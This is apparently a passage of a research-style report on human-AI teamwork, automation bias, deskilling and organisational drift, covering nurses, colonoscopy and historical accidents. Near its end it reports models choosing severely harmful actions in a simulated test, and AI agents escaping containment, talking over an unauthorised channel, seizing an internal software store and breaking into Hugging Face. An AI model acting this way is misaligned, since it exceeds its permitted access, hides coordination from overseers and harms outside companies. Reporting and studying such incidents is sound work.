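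The agent plans to continue at 2:30 if she hasn't replied, so it is treating her silence as consent. This is reasonable for a step she can easily reverse, since she may be busy and the shop is still losing orders. The same rule would be dangerous for a step that is hard to reverse, such as erasing a database.

### Nurses with an AI assistant

The best experimental evidence in this tradition on people working with AI comes from a study of nurses by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The study is probably the unnamed one that Woods summarized on his slides.

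The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about the patient, on a scale that went up to 10. A good rating was high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others. The participants worked under four conditions:

- with no AI help
- with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
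- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's vital signs
- with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants told emergencies from non-emergencies 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions than they did without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. For example, if they would rate emergencies 4 points higher than other cases without AI, a 60 percent improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points, a 100 percent loss would close it, and a 120 percent loss would leave them more worried about the patients who were fine.

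Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants followed a wrong prediction even when the data beside it didn't support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". The experiment therefore shows that these annotations couldn't overcome the bar's influence. A different display might do better, such as one that showed the annotations first and hid the prediction until the nurse had given a rating.

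Following a wrong prediction in this way is automation bias, because the participants had the patients' data in front of them and, without AI, easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong. The researchers don't think that participants were lazy or consciously left the decision to the software. Their further analysis suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. If so, telling nurses to be more careful probably won't eliminate the bias.

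Hospitals may still have reason to use such tools despite the large losses. The midpoints of the two ranges are a 60 percent gain and a 108 percent loss. If every prediction were either very good or very bad, the tool would improve average performance as long as more than about 64 percent of its predictions were good. At 90 percent, the average gain would be about 43 percent, but that figure wouldn't show that a patient whose emergency the tool missed was worse off than with an unaided nurse.

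A tool can also help real patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports on CONCERN, a warning system that draws on nurses' expertise. CONCERN shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5 percent. The Ohio State participants were mostly students looking at old cases on a screen, and they couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague. Nurses on a ward have more ways to catch a bad prediction, though they have less time.

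### Why testing the model alone isn't enough

Knowing how well a nurse and a model each perform alone is not enough to predict how well they will perform together. Suppose the model judges 90 of 100 patients correctly, and the nurse working alone judges 85 correctly, including 8 of the 10 that the model gets wrong. If she overrules the model only on those 8, the pair gets 98 right. If she always follows it, they get 90. If they go wrong whenever either of them would have alone, they get 77.

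*Joint activity testing* measures how people and technology perform together as the work gets harder. Testers plot performance against difficulty to see whether a team declines gradually or collapses, according to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*. They choose cases on which the AI does well, poorly and somewhere in between, and look at these separately instead of averaging them. In the same work, Morey and Rayo say the method is meant to help people anticipate situations outside the test. That goal is ambitious, because the next surprise may be difficult in a way that none of the test cases were.

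Developers test the technology much more often than they test the team. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), who are outside the Ohio State group, make the same complaint in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*. One reason is cost. Morey, Rayo and Woods admit that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests and takes considerable expertise. They invented the method they advocate, but the nurse results are good evidence for it, because no test of the algorithm alone could have produced them.

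They warn against simply patching whatever a test reveals, because every test misses something and a patch can create new faults. They would put more effort into helping people notice and recover from the AI's mistakes. The first of their preliminary design principles is a demanding one, that a machine should show people where it doesn't match the world, even when it hasn't detected the mismatch. A warning tool could do some of this by displaying its assumptions. If the screen shows that the model was trained on data from adult patients, a nurse caring for a nine-year-old can spot the problem without an alarm.

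There is much less evidence on newer AI agents, at least in nursing. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found 13 reports on systems that met its criteria for agents. Only two of them evaluated live work by nurses and AI together, and none of the included studies tested who is accountable for an AI-related error or how patients get redress. The nurse experiment can't provide that evidence, because its software showed a prediction but couldn't ask a question, accept a correction or hand over a task.

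A company could measure those abilities with an exercise like the shop's database failure. After the engineer reads the handover, testers could ask her and the agent the same ten questions, such as which database is live and what will happen at 2:30, and count the answers that match and are correct. They could also plant an ambiguous instruction to see whether the agent asks about it, and measure how long the agent takes to stop after she tells it to. An agent that scores well on solo repairs might do badly on all of these tests.

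### Is a human partner worth the time?

Coordination takes time, so *Ten Challenges* lists controlling this overhead as one of its ten requirements. In the shop example, eight orders failed during two minutes of discussion at a 4 percent failure rate, but those customers could try again. The poor handover permanently lost 300 orders. A one-line summary would have been enough if the old database had held nothing unique and the agent's steps had all been easy to undo.

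Badly timed coordination can also cause accidents. Klein and colleagues cite cases in which air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist, and the pilots then skipped critical steps. An agent that interrupts an engineer every few minutes to confirm something trivial could cause the engineer to miss steps too. Teams that know they can't coordinate well sometimes choose a simpler plan, which is also a good option with agents. If a company divides the work so that the agent and the engineer rarely touch the same system, they have less to tell each other.

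People are poor judges of how much time AI tools save them. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to time the work instead of asking people whether the agent saved them time.

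The more fundamental objection is that a capable agent may do better without a human partner. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* reports supporting evidence from six emergency departments, where triage nurses predicted whether each adult patient would need admission and researchers compared their predictions with a model's. According to the medical information service epocrates, the model was right 85.4 percent of the time and the nurses 81.6 percent. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

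A hospital has little reason to use a nurse's time for this prediction. But the researchers combined the nurses' and the model's separate answers, so the study doesn't show what would happen if nurses and the model could question or correct each other. Someone on the ward also has to use the prediction to find a bed, and that person needs to know if the model is missing information, such as news of a bus crash that will fill the beds within the hour.

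In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) reject the idea that full autonomy would remove the need for collaboration. They concede that minimizing human involvement makes sense for some jobs, for example in manufacturing. But for fast-moving work with shifting goals, they ask what could be more troublesome than a colleague who does every task perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone. They also point out that people had until then played crucial roles in nearly all of the most challenging deployments of autonomous systems, such as disaster robots and NASA's rovers. Those examples are now old, and today's more capable agents can do many tasks unsupervised.

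Their argument about coordination has held up better because it applies even when the machine is capable. Waymo's cars drive without a human partner, but on the night of the blackout they had to share the streets with firefighters, who needed to know what a stopped car would do next and how to get it moved.

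## Does automation remove the human capacity to adapt?

During the San Francisco blackout, firefighters had to move some of Waymo's stopped cars. Many automated systems rely on people to take over like this when the machine can't handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people less able to step in.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is mainly about process plants, such as power stations, where a computer controls the process and a human operator stands by. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is then left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the computer and taking over if it fails.

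Operators struggle to monitor automation because people can't stay alert for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have no good way to check the computer's decisions, because it decides faster and better than they do, which is why the company installed it.

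Taking over is harder still. A practiced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long time only watching, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly, as a beginner does. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own last adjustment. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

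Her paper is only five pages long and draws mostly on other people's experiments. It explains how operators could lose their abilities, but it doesn't measure how much they lose. It also concerns people who may have to act within minutes, whereas an accountant who checks an AI system's work the next morning has time to look things up.

The worry about AI extends Bainbridge's argument from control rooms to organizations in general. It has four premises:

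1. Surprises will keep happening, however carefully designers plan.
2. People now do most of the adapting when surprises happen.
3. Automation weakens people's ability to adapt.
4. AI does not replace the ability that people lose.

### Will surprises keep happening?

Bainbridge argues that operators should expect surprises because written procedures can't cover every fault. Companies rely on operators to notice the gaps and fill them. Trainers can't rehearse every fault either, because nobody can program a simulator to reproduce one that nobody has thought of. Automation also creates new surprises, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

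Like Woods's second proto-theorem, this premise cannot be disproved. How often surprises happen matters more. A bottling line in a closed hall might go years without a surprise, while a busy emergency room might have several in a week.

Some surprises also don't require anyone to improvise. If the bottling line can stop safely and cheaply, it can stop whenever a sensor reading makes no sense, and a technician can find out why in the morning. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown in such cases. A plane in the air can't stop, so somebody or something has to keep it flying. When a failure develops within seconds, too fast for an operator to help, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She says engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the damage would be unacceptable.

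### Do people do most of the adapting?

Resilience engineers have many cases that support this premise. The nurses at Duke, the dispatchers in San Francisco and the flight crews who reconfigured misbehaving automation all dealt with problems that designers hadn't planned for. But these cases don't measure how much of the adapting people do compared with machines, and researchers who set out to study how people cope will naturally find examples of it.

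The answer also depends on what counts as adapting. An autopilot in rough air corrects the plane's path far more often than the pilots do. Resilience engineers don't count these corrections as adaptation because the designers planned them, which puts them inside the competence envelope. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the premise true almost by definition for older automation, which can only carry out planned responses and so never counts as adapting, however many disturbances it handles.

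AI agents can do things that no programmer specified. If an agent finds its own way around a broken payment system, that should count as adaptation for the same reason that the nurse borrowing a vial does. People probably still do most of the adapting in hospitals and cockpits, where much of the work is physical and agents have little authority. This is less certain at software companies, where an agent can access most of what it would need to make a repair.

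### Five ways to lose the ability

Automation can weaken people's ability to adapt in at least five ways. The table applies them to a hospital that introduces software to calculate and deliver drug doses.

| What people lose | What happens on the ward | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A nurse who once calculated doses hasn't done so for two years | Regular practice without the software |
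| The chance to learn | A new nurse has never calculated a dose | Teaching the skill before providing the software |
| Staff and slack | The hospital has cut one nurse from every shift because the software saves time | Keeping spare staff |
| Contact with the process | A nurse hasn't followed how tonight's dose changed, or why | A display of recent changes, and time to read it |
| Authority | The pump rejects the dose the nurse enters by hand | A way to override the pump |

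A hospital can't make up for all of these losses with training alone, because practice can restore a nurse's arithmetic but can't replace a colleague whose job the hospital has cut.

### When experts stop practicing

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors used to AI performed without it.

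Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using an AI tool with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years of experience on average.

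Something other than AI may have caused part of the drop, because Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the study includes 1,382 colonoscopies from the second period, counting those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The drop persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination.

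The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops. At one of them, the rate fell 12 percentage points from 39.7 percent. Regression to the mean may explain part of these drops, because an unusually high rate over three months is often followed by a more ordinary one, whether or not a clinic adopts new software.

The results from the days with AI also raise doubts. In randomized trials, these tools have increased detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the patients and the doctors' skills had stayed the same, detection with AI should have risen from 28.4 percent to about 36 percent, but it was 25.3 percent. The tool may have been of little use in these clinics, or the doctors may have searched less carefully even when it was on. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would also explain some of the drop on days without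 AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI help. This explanation is more plausible than doctors with decades of experience forgetting within three months how to recognize an adenoma. A doctor who has only stopped searching as thoroughly could presumably recover the habit quickly.

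A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
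|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, neither group was significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool's removal were between 24 percent lower and 12 percent higher than at the start. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31 percent. The two studies measured different things, but the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

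The trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and their group had time to improve for reasons unrelated to AI. The tool did not improve the experienced doctors' performance, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, point out that the Polish doctors still used AI on other days while researchers were measuring their unassisted work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any harm to their skills may have worn off. That would be reassuring about permanent skill loss, but less so about resilience. A software outage usually comes in the middle of regular use, so doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones, without months of unassisted practice in which to recover.

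Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, object to the word "deskilling". They think doctors who leave part of the search to AI may turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Doctors may well shift their attention in this way, but the Polish data don't show it, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors looked. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

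The reply also cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has reduced pilots' manual skills. Automation can affect pilots' thinking differently from their manual skills. Bainbridge describes 1981 research in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the plane were abnormal, but more deeply when the plane itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think. These findings concern an autopilot's effect while it is in use, so they can't show whether years of using one make pilots better or worse at planning without it.

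### When beginners never learn

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, an experience their successors would not have.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI hinders learning at work. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used before, and randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

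The programmers who had AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a person needs to supervise code written by AI.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors. The median programmer in that group hit three, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out what had gone wrong. If this is right, a tool that prevents most errors also takes away most of the practice in dealing with them.

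How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent, almost as much as the group without AI. Four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent. Another four, who kept asking it to check or repair their code, averaged only 24 percent and took the longest. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener learners to begin with.

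The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants had little reason to remember Trio afterwards. At a real job, someone who needed the library every day might catch up. The quiz also tested only knowledge of Trio, which a programmer would need to handle a surprise but which may not be enough.

Other randomized experiments have mostly found similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials totaling 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved people's work at the time but made them perform worse when they later worked alone. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Barcaui with 120 participants, people who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan and colleagues found no such harm among 117 participants. ChatGPT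 improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

There is also evidence that AI speeds up learning. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support workers. Those with two months' experience and an AI assistant performed about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors interpret this as faster learning, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it, because the newcomers had the assistant's help while they worked. Still, an assistant that shows beginners how skilled colleagues handle a complaint could plausibly teach them, especially if they would otherwise have had little coaching.

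Companies that want beginners to practice without AI may find it hard to arrange. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers gave stricter instructions in the next pilot, and about a quarter still did.

### Fewer people, less contact, less authority

There is little direct evidence that AI causes the other three kinds of loss, although they may matter more than the loss of skill. A hospital with expert nurses still can't adapt if they have no spare time, don't know what is happening, or aren't allowed to act.

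A Swedish trial of breast screening shows how a staffing problem could arise. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. With the same reduction, a clinic that used to need 100 hours of reading a week would need only 56. If it kept all its radiologists, it would have 44 spare hours for a backlog or an emergency. If it kept only enough of them for 56 hours, a week without the software would leave 44 hours of scans unread, with no spare hours to catch up.

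The trial doesn't show which of these a clinic would choose, though Woods's law of stretched systems predicts that managers will soon fill the spare hours.

People can lose track of what a process is doing even when they keep their skills and their jobs. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't get that time. An engineer who joins an AI agent's repair halfway through has the same problem, though a good handover helps.

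People can lose authority through design, as the 737 MAX pilots did when MCAS kept overriding them, or through management. Liu and colleagues argue that noticing a problem has limited value if nobody has permission to pause the system or redirect a case. This is good advice, but they base it on general guidance about managing AI risks and don't measure how much authority people lose when AI is introduced.

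Workers sometimes keep their authority and stay in practice by breaking rules. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This switching meant that somebody at the plant still knew how to run it by hand, though the managers probably saw it as a discipline problem.

### Could AI do the adapting instead?

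In 2018, Woods called catching unexpected problems a fundamentally human capability. There was little reason to doubt him then, but there is more now because AI agents can complete much longer tasks than they could at the beginning of 2026 and score far higher on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to them. An agent that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle may also be able to work out why a hospital's booking system has started rejecting patients.

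AI also has some advantages over people in the areas where automation does damage. A model doesn't lose a skill by not using it for two years, and it is available at any hour. If a company runs out of remote helpers, as Waymo seems to have done, it could start a thousand more copies of an agent within minutes, provided it has the computing power. That would give the company far more capacity for maneuver than any number of spare employees it could afford.

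In some tasks, it is already hard to see what humans contribute. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76 percent, and those who couldn't scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial offers little support for human judgment, since the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that outperformed them.

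But the written cases already contained the relevant facts, and nothing changed while the doctors were thinking. In a puzzle, too, a wrong step usually hurts no one, and nobody else is changing the puzzle at the same time. In a live failure, some facts are missing, other people are making their own repairs, and a wrong step may destroy the only copy of the data. High scores are a good reason to test agents in live disruptions, but they don't show how the agents would do in them.

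Copies of one model may also fail together. Suppose the same unfamiliar fault hits 50 hospitals, and any one team, human or AI, has an 80 percent chance of finding a fix. If 50 human teams work independently, about 40 will succeed, and the other 10 can copy their fix. If the hospitals use copies of one model that always succeed or fail together, there is an 80 percent chance that all 50 find the fix and a 20 percent chance that none does. An average of 40 hospitals find the fix themselves either way, but when the copies fail, no hospital has a fix to share.

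Real copies will fall somewhere between these extremes, because they see different information and their answers vary partly at random. Hospitals could also use models from different developers. Human teams aren't fully independent either, since many had the same training.

A surprise can also disable the AI that is supposed to respond to it. If a repair agent runs on the cloud service that fails, it can't repair the service, however capable it is. The company can keep a backup agent elsewhere, but it has to plan this in advance and make sure the backup can still reach the broken system. People have similar weaknesses because they need phones and passwords, but a nurse can still walk to another floor when the network is down.

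AI is most likely to replace lost human capacity in work done almost entirely in software, where an agent can see what is happening, try something and undo it. It is least likely to do so when someone has to move a car, examine a patient or persuade a suspicious doctor. For many jobs between these extremes, the evidence doesn't yet support a confident answer.

### Three versions of the conclusion

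The argument is convincing if limited to the claim that automation *can* take away particular human abilities. The learning experiments support this claim well, though the evidence on experienced doctors is mixed.

A stronger conclusion is that organizations will usually lose human adaptive capacity if they automate and do nothing to protect it. This is plausible because managers have obvious reasons to cut spare staff and skip practice that seems unnecessary. But the evidence on skill covers only a few tasks, and the claims about staff, contact and authority rest mainly on reasoning and individual cases.

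A loss of human ability isn't enough to support the strongest conclusion, that automation leaves the whole system worse off when surprises come, because automation may also prevent many of the problems that people used to handle. *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, usefully distinguishes preventing mistakes from recovering from them. It warns that a company can get better at preventing common injuries while getting worse at containing the rare events that kill people. The article offers no data, but simple arithmetic shows that this is possible.

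Suppose an organization has 100 problems a year, 90 routine and 10 surprises. Its staff fail to solve 2 of the routine problems and 3 of the surprises. The organization then buys software that solves all 90 routine problems. The staff get less practice and now fail to solve 4 of the surprises. Total failures have fallen from 5 to 4, although the staff have become worse at adapting.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage each failure does. If an unsolved surprise does ten times as much harm as an unsolved routine problem, the total damage rises from 32 units to 40. A manager who counts only failures would report a 20 percent improvement, although the damage grew by 25 percent. If an AI agent can solve 2 of the 4 surprises that the staff cannot, the total damage falls to 20 units.

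## Drift into failure and normalization of deviance

An organization can lose its ability to adapt without anyone deciding to give it up. A hospital cancels one practice session, nothing bad happens, and the next cancellation seems safer than the first. *Drift into failure* is slow movement toward an accident through small steps that each looked reasonable. *Normalization of deviance* is the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because nothing bad has followed. Two related ideas are *migration toward the boundary* and *practical drift*. People often merge the four, but they come from different accidents and describe different mechanisms, so an investigator needs different evidence for each.

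### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights and added heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

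In an interview with Retro Report, Vaughan describes how this worked. Engineers tested the first damaged joint, thought they understood it, and accepted it. The next launch went well. When the damage came back, they already had a precedent for accepting it, and NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

According to Newswise, Vaughan concluded that managers had followed NASA's rules for accepting risk, and that doing so led to the fatal launch. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'," she writes in a passage that Aerossurance quotes. Her account would be wrong if managers had believed the launch was unsafe and gone ahead anyway. The hardest evidence for her to explain is a teleconference the night before, in which contractor engineers objected to launching in the cold. The presidential commission found that managers broke rules by not telling their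 superiors about the dispute.

Jones offers a rival explanation in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Apollo engineers had estimated such a high chance of another fatal accident that managers ended risk analysis to avoid alarming the public. The shuttle's designers therefore accepted a high and unknown risk. On this view, the shuttle was dangerous from its first flight and didn't drift into danger. Jones may be right about the design, but that doesn't explain why NASA kept flying after it had seen the damage.

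The loss of Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's account of normalization of deviance. A few days afterwards, the shuttle program manager held up a piece of insulating foam like the one that had hit the wing and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan points out that someone in the same job could have said this about O-ring damage before 1986.

### Zeebrugge

Work can migrate toward the boundary of safe performance without anyone seeing a warning sign and explaining it away. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as taking place in a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers move it away from the second by saving effort. Both pressures push the work toward the third.

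One of his cases is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Several departments and outside companies had each made savings or changes that seemed reasonable to them, but none could see how their choices combined with the others'. Added equipment and overloaded trucks made the ship less stable. The company had also moved it to a route with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and the crew were short of time.

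Rasmussen adds that extra safeguards can hide the drift. When a system has several defenses, a breach in one has no visible effect, so nobody corrects it. He expects such defenses to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

Evidence that an accident resulted from independent failures that happened to coincide would count against Rasmussen's explanation of it. His general theory would be in doubt if organizations under strong cost pressure, with little opposing pressure, stayed well within the safe limit for years. He also claims that if an extra precaution had blocked the act that set off an accident, another act would very likely have set it off later. This is almost untestable, because nobody can rerun an accident such as Zeebrugge with the precaution in place.

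### Two helicopters over Iraq

Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Practical drift is the slow separation of local practice from written procedure as each unit adapts the rules to its own work. This causes no trouble while the units work separately, but when they suddenly depend on one another, each assumes that the others still follow the written rules. The helicopter crews, for example, were transmitting an identification code that the fighter pilots didn't expect in that area.

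Snook's explanation would be wrong if the units had followed the written procedures all along and the procedures were faulty. It would also be wrong if each unit had known how the others really worked.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Sidney Dekker's 2011 book *Drift into Failure* is about an idea he had already described under that name in an earlier paper, *Why we need new accident models*. The paper describes an Alaska Airlines MD-80 that crashed off California in 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. A large screw that moved the plane's horizontal tail had worn out the thread of its nut.

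In the 1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. Alaska Airlines' interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the schedule changed to once every eight months, which for Alaska was about 2,550 flight hours. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators had shaped the maintenance standards, so the organizations that were supposed to prevent an accident helped create the conditions for it. Mechanics also measured the wear in the thread, but nobody required them to track the readings.

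Dekker attributes the drift to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can measure the money it saves by greasing a screw less often, but can't easily measure the safety it gives up. If the plane lands, the decision seems to have been safe.

The last step was larger than the word "drift" suggests. It lengthened the interval by almost 60 percent and removed the limit on flight hours. The recovered screw also showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous service, which suggests an ordinary maintenance failure. It may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Under the original schedule, one missed job would have meant about 600 hours, so the longer interval had made a common kind of mistake much more dangerous. Dekker's account would be wrong if the thread would have failed under the original schedule too, or if the people who approved the extensions had recognized the danger.

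### One accident, explained four ways

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to update its payment servers. The manual requires a nightly backup and a trial run of every update on a copy of the system. After a year, the agent erases a week of payments that nobody can recover.

| Explanation | What happened during the year | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Rehearsals showed a warning that a backup was incomplete. Engineers investigated, judged it harmless, and later accepted bigger gaps | Notes that justify each gap by pointing to earlier ones |
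| Migration toward the boundary | Engineers skimmed the agent's plans to save effort, while managers cut rehearsals and storage to save money | Falling review times and budgets in several departments |
| Practical drift | The storage team quietly switched to weekly backups, while the server team still relied on nightly ones | A mismatch between the manual and the backup log |
| Drift into failure | A review board approved weekly backups and then wider permissions for the agent, each time because nothing had gone wrong | A series of approved changes and no broken rules |

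More than one of these accounts can be true, and Dekker based his partly on Vaughan's and Rasmussen's. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An audit that compares the work with the manual would detect the storage team's unannounced switch, but would find nothing wrong if the board had approved it.

### What 300 clean runs can show

AI may speed up drift because an agent can quickly build a long record of success. Alaska Airlines took eleven years to extend its greasing interval from 700 hours to 2,550. An agent might successfully complete 300 tasks in an afternoon, which sounds like a lot of experience.

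If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes the chance 5 percent:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
```

300 clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a company that used the agent 100,000 times a year would have about 1,000 failures. It would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to one failure in 10,000.

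Suppose the true failure rate is one in 1,000 runs, and the company gives the agent wider permissions after every 300 clean runs. The agent has a 74 percent chance of getting through the first 300 runs without a failure, and a 41 percent chance of getting through 900 and having its permissions widened three times. By then a failure could do far more damage, although the company still has little evidence that failures are rare.

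The calculation also favors the agent, because it assumes that somebody notices every failure and that future tasks resemble past ones. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing relied on a similar argument for MCAS, telling regulators that the software's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

A model update can make an agent's past record much less useful even if its permissions stay the same. Anthropic gave several of its models a simulated version of a security test that had gone wrong. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts behavior in real systems. A customer who replaces one model with another can't know in advance whether the rate will rise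 or fall, so the count of clean runs should start again.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel nobody had authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI's response and the earlier incidents in training were outside their investigation, so the history of the warnings comes mainly from OpenAI itself:

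| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the unauthorized channel, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to a security test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. They took it offline and made repairs |
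| July 7 | Security tests resumed |
| July 19 | Another alert came, after agents had regained internet access on July 8 and broken into Hugging Face on July 11–13 |
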